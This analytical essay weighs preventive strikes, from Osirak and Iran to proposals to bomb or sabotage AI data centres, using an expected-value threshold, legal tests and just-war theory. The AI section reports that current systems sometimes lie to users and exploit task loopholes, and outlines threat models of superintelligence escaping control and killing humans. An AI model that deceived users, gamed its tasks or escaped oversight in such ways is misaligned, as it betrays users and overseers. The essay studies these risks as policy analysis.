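Without a strike, the expected number of deaths is p × L. With one, it is C + (1 − r) × p × L. Striking therefore saves lives on average if r × p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a strike's expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

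p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a raid and the fighting after it would kill 2,000 people and halve the risk of a nuclear attack. If the attack would kill 40,000 people, the raid saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if the chance of an attack without it is above 10 percent (2,000 divided by half of 40,000). If the attack would kill 4 million, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A government following this arithmetic would then act on a hundredth of the probability, without having learned anything new about the enemy's plans.

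Elkana's complaint implied that talk of annihilation lowers the bar for force. The formula supports this, but it does not show that lowering the bar is a mistake. If the weapon would kill 4 million people, a government that required a 10 percent chance of its use before acting would be careless with its citizens' lives.

The probability p combines the chance that the enemy gets the weapon with the chance that he then uses it. If Iran had an even chance of getting a bomb, a 1 in 500 chance that it would then use one would be enough to reach a threshold of 0.1 percent. Netanyahu therefore did not need to show that Iran's rulers could not be deterred. On these numbers, a government 99 percent sure that deterrence would work should still strike. But no intelligence service can tell a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 5,000 chance, and the second would fall well below the threshold. Evidence about the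 enemy's intentions therefore hardly affects the decision.

What matters much more is whether the strike would work. The table gives the threshold for a strike that costs 2,000 lives.

| Share of the risk removed | If the catastrophe would kill 40,000 | If it would kill 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5% | Never worthwhile | 10% |
| Zero or less | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

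A strike that removes 0.5 percent of an existential risk has to meet the same 10 percent threshold as one that halves a risk a hundredth the size. So it mattered a great deal that Barak expected Israel, acting alone in 2025, to delay Iran's program by no more than about a month. The threshold also depends on the harm the strike might cause. A 1 percent chance that it sets off a war killing 200,000 people adds 2,000 expected deaths, which doubles every threshold in the table.

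The government also has to compare the strike with the best alternative. If an agreement would remove 40 percent of the risk without killing anyone, a strike that removes 50 percent improves on it by only 10 percentage points. The threshold for the 4 million case then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

Leaders who speak of survival are mostly talking about L, while Netanyahu's critics in the security services mostly talked about the other quantities. Dagan warned of a regional war, which is a claim about C. Diskin said that many experts thought an attack would speed up Iran's work on a bomb, which would make r negative.

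### When a strike makes the danger worse

No probability of catastrophe can justify a strike that makes the catastrophe more likely, and the larger the potential loss, the stronger the case against such a strike. Suppose a raid would kill 2,000 people directly and raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 5.5 percent. If the weapon would kill 40,000 people, the raid adds 200 expected deaths to those 2,000. If the weapon would kill 4 million, the raid adds 20,000. A leader who believes that the nation's survival is at stake should therefore demand especially good evidence that bombing will help.

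*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the Osirak raid had mixed effects. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to the bomb, but it also triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. Though grossly inefficient, that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

If this is correct, Begin was right to be suspicious but should not have said he had no doubt about an Iraqi bomb. A government that wants the option of a bomb may not start building one for years, if ever.

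The covert program relied on enriched uranium. Eight days after the raid, France's ambassador had told the Security Council that it would be absurd for a country that wanted a bomb to build a reactor like Osirak, because it could buy centrifuges instead. France had sold Iraq the reactor and was defending itself, but Iraq did turn to enrichment. The program's size and its progress towards a bomb surprised the UN inspectors who went in after Iraq's defeat in 1991, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

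A defender of the raid can reply that Israel wanted to force Iraq onto a slower route. The Israeli ambassador told the Council that Iraq could have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-1980s, and Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. This defense works only if Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb by then. Some critics think the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. The outcome was also partly luck. The covert program ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors, which nobody in Begin's cabinet could have foreseen. The raid probably reduced the danger for a few years but had increased it by the end of the decade.

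Israel's raid on Syria seems to have worked better. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests the results differ because limited attacks may halt a program for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may then intensify its efforts or move them underground, while the attacker gets a false sense of security. Iran had far more expertise than Syria. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) notes that inspectors could not trace Iran's enriched uranium after the June 2025 strikes. Nobody outside Iran could therefore say with confidence whether the strikes had reduced the risk.

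### Bismarck's objection

A preventive attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less safe. In *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, Silverstone (2016) calls this the preventive war paradox and illustrates it with Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who refused several times to fight such a war.

By 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany four years earlier. It was reorganising its army, which would add 144,000 soldiers, and trying to buy 10,000 saddle horses. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, thought France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877. He estimated that fighting then would kill 100,000 more Germans than fighting immediately, so he urged an early attack.

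Moltke's estimate is a rare historical example of the calculation done with a number. But he treated the later war as certain. If the chance of it was only 30 percent, waiting would lead to an expected 30,000 extra deaths by his figures, while attacking would turn a possible war into a definite one. France and Germany did not fight again until 1914.

Bismarck also feared a French attack and accepted that Germany would win an early war, but he doubted that winning would make Germany safer. He expected Russia, Austria and Britain to unite against a country that had attacked merely to stop a neighbour from recovering. He had some evidence for this, since the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, reacted to the talk of war by having his foreign secretary explore an alliance with Russia. When Moltke and others pressed for an attack on Russia in 1887, Bismarck refused again, comparing preventive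 war to "committing suicide for fear of death".

The objection fits some cases better than others. Destroying one building is a much smaller act than invading a great power, and no coalition formed against Israel after its strikes in 1981 or 2007. The other half of Silverstone's argument, that a defeated enemy will want revenge and try harder to recover, fits Iraq after Osirak much better.

The standard counterexample is Germany in 1936, when Hitler's army was still weak and France and Britain could have stopped it by force. British leaders feared that force would leave Europe unstable and would not solve their security problem. In hindsight, almost any outcome would have been better than what followed. But according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others used the same reasoning to argue for preventive war against Stalin's Soviet Union while only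 the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. They may have been lucky, but anyone who cites 1936 as proof that prevention works should also count this case.

### When both sides do the sum

An Iranian general who saw a small chance of an Israeli nuclear attack on Tehran could use the same formula. In the Council debate on Osirak, Tunisia's foreign minister asked what would happen if others turned Israel's arguments against it. Spain's ambassador warned that if other countries tried to destroy the nuclear capacity Israel was said to have, they would start a conflict of "incalculable proportions".

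Each side's calculation also affects the other's. If Iran's leaders expect Israel to strike before they have a bomb, they have a reason to build one faster or to attack first. Israel then has a reason to raise its estimate of the danger and strike sooner. The two governments could therefore start a war that neither wanted, even if each reasoned correctly from what it knew.

A large C usually prevents this. If the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons, C may be about as large as L, and the threshold for a strike that only halves the risk then rises above 100 percent. This helps explain why nuclear-armed rivals have mostly avoided attacking one another. It also gives a government considering a preventive strike a strong reason to act before the enemy has a bomb, when the government has the least evidence of what the enemy would do with one.

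### Imminence and the Osirak debate

The legality of using force does not depend on expected deaths. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another but, in Article 51, preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this excludes any first strike. Many lawyers accept a somewhat wider rule, which the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, set out after a British force crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that rebels in Canada were using. Webster argued that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation".

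Webster's test, the classic statement of the imminence requirement, concerns how soon an attack will come and whether anything else could stop it. The number of people the attack would kill is not part of the test, so a government comes no closer to meeting it by raising its estimate of deaths from 40,000 to 4 million.

On 12 June 1981 Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the Osirak raid at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981) as "an elementary act of self-preservation". He invoked Article 51 and said that Israel had waited until the "eleventh hour". He quoted several legal scholars, including Humphrey Waldock, by then president of the World Court. Waldock had written in 1952 that the Charter could not require a state to accept "the first and perhaps fatal blow". But he was writing about a state facing an "assailant", and Iraq had no nuclear weapon.

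Blum also complained that it was apparently lawful to create an instrument that could destroy several hundred thousand Israelis, but unlawful to stop the process before it was complete. He was in effect asking the Council to consider the size of the possible loss. He came closest to mentioning the Holocaust when he said that Jews had "survived the most terrible of tests".

Three days later, at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, argued that Israel failed the *Caroline* test because Begin and the air force commander had described many months of planning and rehearsal. That evidence is not quite conclusive, since a government can rehearse for an emergency long before it happens. The British ambassador said there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity". Otunnu also used Nazi history against Israel, recalling that German defendants at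 Nuremberg had called the invasions of Norway and Denmark self-defence and that the tribunal had rejected the argument.

On 19 June the Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. Uganda and East Germany had asked for sanctions, but the Council imposed none, so Israel faced little penalty for acting on a legal argument the Council had rejected.

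### Survival and the last window of opportunity

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, relied on this passage in *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) to argue that states have "more leeway" when the danger of being wrong is existential.

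The opinion gives him little support. The court was considering which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself. It did not say that a threat to survival lets a state start defending itself earlier. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor in Britain who considered the June 2025 strikes lawful, quoted another passage of the opinion in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). In that passage, the court affirmed every state's right to survival but tied it to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51".

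The main legal dispute in 2025 was over a test that Schmitt had proposed in 2003. It allows a state to strike first in the last window of opportunity to defend itself, provided that the enemy is able to attack and has irrevocably committed itself to doing so. Israel adopted the phrase, and Meron told the Conference on Disarmament that June 2025 had been "the 11th hour, the last window of opportunity". Schmitt found some support for each condition:

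- **Commitment to attack.** Iran's leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction. If they did not mean it, Schmitt thought, they should bear the risk of being misunderstood.
- **Ability to attack.** Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. Because such weapons are so dangerous, Schmitt thought it reasonable to count the likelihood that Iran would soon get one.
- **Last opportunity.** Iran might soon have hidden a finished weapon underground. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack, so diplomacy may not have run its course.

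He called it a tough case on which reasonable lawyers would disagree. His analysis shows how a claim about survival can lower a legal standard. He keeps all three conditions but interprets each more generously because the threat is nuclear.

A reply in Opinio Juris, *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025), pointed out that Schmitt had been stricter in 2022, when he wrote about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and insisted that the enemy must actually be able to attack. It also asked how soon "near-term" acquisition had to be, and whether a country with weak bombs could lawfully strike earlier than one that could destroy deep bunkers. Barak's "zone of immunity" argument had depended on that difference between Israeli and American bombs.

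The same article counted at most four states that accept the test (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel) and 120 that reject it. The 120 are the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has declared that nobody should reinterpret Article 51. A joint declaration is weak evidence of what each government would say about a particular threat. But a new rule of customary law needs broad acceptance, and four states are far too few.

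Tsagourias prefers a broader understanding of imminence that includes how grave the attack would be, how probable it is and whether the state will get another chance to stop it. The first two correspond to L and p in the threshold formula. Neither writer pays as much attention to whether the strike would work. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) argued that the law does not require good prospects of success, since Poland had a right to defend itself in 1939 even though it was bound to lose. That argument is persuasive for a country under invasion but less so for a preventive strike, which a government justifies entirely by the future danger it will remove.

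*A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* nevertheless agreed that preventive self-defence is unlawful. It defended the operation on the ground that Israel and Iran were already fighting, directly and through groups such as Hezbollah. If so, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent, although the force it used still had to be necessary and proportionate. According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic thought the strikes "almost certainly illegal". He doubted that occasional missiles from Iran's allies could justify bombing its nuclear sites and killing its military leadership. The ongoing-war argument at least relies on attacks that had happened, but Netanyahu had presented the operation mainly as prevention.

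### Illegal but legitimate

The second war was harder to defend in law. Before it began, Schmitt and two colleagues had said that no similar justification existed, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). By then Israel and Iran had agreed to a ceasefire, and the first war had set back Iran's nuclear program. *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), from the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, argued instead that the war satisfied the *Caroline* test through the last-window doctrine. This treats the two tests as the same standard, although Schmitt had proposed the last-window test because he thought the *Caroline* test too strict.

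Many Western governments did not object to the attack. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister acknowledged that the operation did not comply with legal norms but called it justified for global security. In 1981, by contrast, Margaret Thatcher had condemned the Osirak raid as a grave breach of international law, and the United States had voted for Resolution 487.

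An article in Just Security offers two explanations. Governments may have regarded the war as illegal but legitimate, as many regarded NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. Or they may have been returning to a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, under which a state's survival came before its other legal duties. The article is sympathetic to Israel's position but warns that any state could abuse such a right.

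The first explanation seems stronger. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had few friends left. Western leaders also had reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Their tolerance therefore does not show that they would accept a claim of existential danger made by a less powerful country or against a less hated government.

### Just fear and supreme emergency

Expected-value arithmetic treats deaths as interchangeable. The people killed at Osirak died because of what Saddam might have done years later. Even if the raid could be expected to save more lives than it took, whether Israel had the right to kill those people remains an open question.

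In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer looked for a standard between the *Caroline* test, which he thought too strict, and preventive war to stop a rival from growing stronger, which he rejected. He argued that a state's fear justifies striking first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in June 1967. He did not think boasts and threats were enough by themselves, so he would reject Begin's rule if it meant attacking an enemy merely for its words.

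The Osirak strike is harder to justify than Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. Blum told the Security Council that an Iraqi charter of February 1980 had committed Iraq to all-out war against Israel, and such a commitment is good evidence of hostile intent. The argument that a reactor is more dangerous to bomb once it is hot gives a reason not to wait. But an unfinished reactor was a much more distant danger than an Egyptian army in Sinai. Iran in 2025 was closer to a weapon than Iraq had been, though Khamenei had apparently not ordered one.

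Walzer used another idea, supreme emergency (Churchill's phrase), to describe what a state may do in a war once its survival is in doubt. He argued that Britain could be excused for bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when it had few other ways to fight back and a Nazi victory seemed close. He did not excuse the bombing that continued after the danger had receded. For Walzer, the danger had to be both extraordinary and close. A leader who compares an enemy to Hitler is claiming that the danger is extraordinary, but on Walzer's view must still show that it is close.

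The philosopher David Luban defended a limited right to wage preventive war in his article *Preventive War* (2004). He thought the probability of an attack mattered more than how soon it would come. He would let a likely victim strike a rogue state, meaning one with a militaristic government, a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. He opposed a general right of preventive war because too many states would use it against one another.

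Saddam's Iraq, which had invaded Iran nine months before the Osirak raid, fits Luban's description of a rogue state well. Many Israelis would say the same of Iran. But Luban requires a high probability of attack, so he would not accept a strike on a 0.1 percent chance merely because the loss would be enormous. His rule also lets the threatened state decide whether its enemy is a rogue, though it is the state most likely to misjudge this.

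To address this problem, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that a government wanting to strike should first make its case to an international body and accept an investigation after the strike, with penalties if its claims proved false. Israel could hardly have announced its plan for Osirak in advance without losing the surprise that protected its pilots. An investigation afterwards would have been easier to arrange. Begin would have had to explain the quotation his officials could not trace, the underground plant nobody could find, and his certainty that Saddam would use a bomb.

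## AI as an existential threat and proposals to stop it by force

Several people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life want governments to be ready to bomb or sabotage the data centres where companies develop it. Some of them cite Israel's attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents. They are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Leading AI companies are openly trying to build it.

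### Two fears about superintelligence

A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that programmers write line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well at its tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can set a system's goals by editing its weights, or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

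If an AI system became far more capable than people and had goals that conflicted with theirs, it might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of doing something else. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early example in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

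This could happen quickly if AI systems took over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research 100 times as fast as a human. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk. There is better evidence that developers cannot fully control AI, because existing systems sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite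 their developers' efforts, but predicting extinction from this behavior still requires a series of forecasts.

The other fear is that a rival state would own a superintelligence that obeyed it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a state might locate every enemy missile submarine, or build a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation, so that its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. They compare its advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

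Losing control of AI and being dominated by an enemy that has it are both existential threats, but in the first case humanity would die and in the second a state might lose its independence. Which projects to stop also depends on the threat. Someone who fears losing control has a reason to stop every sufficiently advanced project, including those of their own country and its allies, and should worry most about careless developers. Someone who fears domination should worry most about a competent enemy and has no reason to stop their own government's project.

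The arguments for force also differ. Begin and Netanyahu had to claim that an enemy would use a bomb despite the threat of retaliation. Someone who fears losing control of AI doesn't need that claim, because a developer with no hostile intentions could cause the catastrophe and would die in it. Persuasion should also be more likely to work than it was with Iraq or Iran, since a developer who accepts the danger would not want to continue. The fear that a rival will use AI to dominate others is closer to Moltke's case for attacking France in 1875, and it depends on what the rival would do with its power.

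A government can also fear one outcome so much that it accepts a greater risk of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Second World War for the chance that an atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

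### Force behind an agreement

Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a section on pre-emptive action, but his example is nanotechnology. He supposes that a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make objects with atomic precision, and that other laboratories will soon have one. Tiny self-copying robots that could destroy all life would be much easier to build than a defence against them. Most countries would presumably agree to regulate assemblers. Bostrom argues that the others should come under pressure to join, and that if persuasion failed, the coalition would have to use or threaten force.

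Bostrom requires that existential catastrophe be highly probable without intervention. The coalition should use no more force than it needs to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and perhaps compensate the people of the country it attacks. But the target need not have threatened anyone. Bostrom would treat a government's mere decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as "an act of aggression" because of the risk it imposes on everyone else. Since democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger, and seeing this one might be "the end", he also wanted the public to discuss the ethics of such a strike in advance.

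He did not extend this argument to AI, though he listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might die out. In the same paper he recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed using force against AI projects in an article published by TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and he had not signed it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, limit the computing power anyone could use, and track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which AI systems run. If a country outside an agreement on these measures was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, governments should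 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he was not, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that governments should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

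This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to start a nuclear war, but a strike could still provoke one. By the threshold formula, a strike with a 1 percent chance of causing a war that kills a billion people is worthwhile if it halves a risk of extinction above about 0.25 percent. Yudkowsky puts that risk close to 100 percent, so the proposal is not reckless given his beliefs. For anyone who doubts those beliefs, or doubts that bombing would halve the risk, it could be extremely reckless.

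Yudkowsky also argued that governments must state beforehand what would make them attack, so that nobody miscalculates. He hoped that a clear warning would make the attack unnecessary. Begin and Olmert gave no such warning because surprise protected their pilots.

### The draft treaty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A draft treaty on the book's website would ban superintelligence everywhere. Under *Article XII*, a country that has joined may use force on these terms:

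- **Evidence.** There must be "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to.
- **Other measures first.** Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come before force.
- **Means.** A country may sabotage the project by computer, seize chips or destroy hardware, so long as this is necessary and proportionate.
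- **Limits.** It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and must stop once the threat has gone.
- **Explanation and review.** It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and an Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

These limits are stricter than those Israel accepted in its wars with Iran. By October 2026 Netanyahu was calling the fall of the regime the only acceptable solution, but the treaty would rule that out as a war aim.

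The standard of proof is lower than the phrase "credible evidence" suggests. *Article II* of the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out "the destruction of humanity", and treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build it. An attacker would therefore have to prove only that the developer broke the limits. That breach would serve as proof of intent, as an enemy's threats did for Begin.

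The limits could be low. Scher and colleagues propose that countries prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system already in use around the world in 2025, took about four times that. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, which is a reasonable argument for caution. But combined with a presumption like the one in *Article II*, such a limit would let a government treat the training of a fairly ordinary system as an attempt at superintelligence.

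The review is weak as well. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consent, so either country could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Buchanan and Keohane wanted governments to make their case to an international body before a preventive strike as well as after.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Israel relied on after bombing Osirak, and claims that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Most such actions would be preventive, because the attackers would be destroying chips before anyone had built the system they feared. Countries that join the treaty can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot sign away the rights of countries that stay out, which are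 the most likely targets. A note in the draft justifies such severe measures by claiming that one superintelligence built by a non-signatory would pose a danger comparable to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

MIRI responds to the worry about war by arguing that frightened states may attack one another's AI projects with or without a treaty, and that an agreement would give them less reason to attack by providing inspections and a way to settle disputes. This is plausible for countries inside the agreement, but the treaty might make attacks on countries outside it more likely, since a member considering an attack would know that the other members had promised not to punish it.

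### Objections to a halt

Someone can accept that AI is an existential threat and still reject the proposed treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue "far less fully" for two of their claims than for the others, namely that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. Dagan similarly took Iran's nuclear program very seriously but thought that bombing it was stupid.

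Scher and colleagues also reply to several other objections, including that governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is clearer. They answer that researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. Like the hot-reactor argument, this implies that the last safe moment to act comes before the best evidence arrives. Waiting is risky here because a trained system is a file that people can copy.

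Another objection is that a halt would give governments dangerous powers, such as tracking researchers and restricting what they study. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This reply is strong only if someone is likely to build such a system soon, which they consider unlikely because they expect that nobody will know how to make a superintelligence obey.

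The most common practical objection is that the United States and China would never agree. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and propose smaller steps first, such as hotlines and shared information about chips. Yudkowsky also did not expect governments to adopt his plan, but he published it because he thought anything less would fail.

### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They reject the idea of voluntarily halting AI development when it produces dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. They also doubt that a treaty would last "without the threat of force".

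Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give one country control of the world or to escape human control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Governments would start with spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail. If that did not work, they might openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing will probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods are so easy.

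In their view, the great powers are already in this situation, but governments need to keep it stable. They should tell one another which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service. They should also keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and terrorists, whom the threat might not deter.

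The comparison with nuclear deterrence obscures when a government would have to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before the harm occurs, based on intelligence about what a training run might produce. MAIM is therefore a standing threat of preventive attack, and it depends on the kind of forecast that divided Israeli and American intelligence over Iran. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project too risky, so the most suspicious government would determine how much evidence is enough to justify an attack.

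They also combine the two fears, treating a rival's AI as a danger to other states whether or not the rival can control it, which makes almost any advanced project a target. Netanyahu argued similarly in 2015 that Iran could get a bomb by cheating on the nuclear deal or by keeping it. In both arguments, evidence that the other side is behaving responsibly gives little reassurance.

A victim of sabotage would have trouble telling what the attacker wanted. If the United States disabled a Chinese training run while continuing its own, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that it wanted a monopoly, even if American officials were sincerely afraid of losing control. They might then retaliate or hide their next project. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the concern about hidden projects by pointing out that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would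 still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Researchers at MIRI consider the risk of catastrophe in a future of mutual sabotage unacceptable.

### Osirak and Iran as precedents

When critics of the *Time* article pointed out that arms-control agreements normally bind only the countries that sign them, Yudkowsky agreed that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited the Osirak raid as a precedent, claiming that without it Iraq "might well have possessed nuclear weapons" when it invaded Kuwait. One reader thought Israel had been right to bomb the reactor but objected that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The reader also noted that nuclear weapons had spread much less than many experts once feared, even though countries had never agreed to bomb anyone suspected of building a reactor.

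Yudkowsky's claim about Iraq is also doubtful, given Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the raid set off Iraq's covert weapons program. If she is right, bombing a data centre could likewise turn a visible AI project into a secret one that its backers pursue with more determination.

Scher and colleagues list as precedents the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created and that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in about 2010. They also include Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments use force against technologies they consider dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that force works. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again within nine months of the June 2025 strikes.

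An AI project might recover even faster than a nuclear one. Engineers can copy a system's weights to another site before an attack, even though large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a country that lost two-thirds of its chips could train an equally capable system on the rest a year later. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware.

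Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet as a model of covert sabotage. To show what frightened governments may contemplate, they also cite Russell's case for attacking the Soviet Union and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, so these two cases also show governments deciding to accept a danger that some observers thought intolerable.

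### What governments said in late 2026

By autumn 2026, political leaders were openly discussing the risk of losing control of AI. In September, the Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that extinction warnings from researchers at the American AI company Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

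In mid-November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. However, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for AI development to slow down. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

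President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen a few days later. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Trump has been inconsistent about the danger. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By November he was saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Reuters quoted him that month as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China.

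Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office titled the statement "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction.

None of these statements contains a threat to attack another country's AI program. Bessent and Burnham spoke about keeping humans in charge, and Trump expected to build his "guardrails" jointly with Xi. Governments may have made threats in private or prepared sabotage in secret. But MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, works only if each side knows that the other is ready to attack, and no one could learn that from these leaders' public statements.

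## Would the same effects appear with AI?

No government is known to have attacked another country's AI project for fear of extinction, so there is no cabinet decision to examine like the one on Osirak. The available evidence comes from survey experiments, studies of how states treat dangers that threaten everyone, and a comparison with the Israeli cases. It bears on both of Elkana's claims, that talk of annihilation narrows debate and that it makes force easier to justify.

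### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of warnings about AI already make a similar argument, that the warnings narrow debate. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. These critics worry that attention to extinction leaves less for problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

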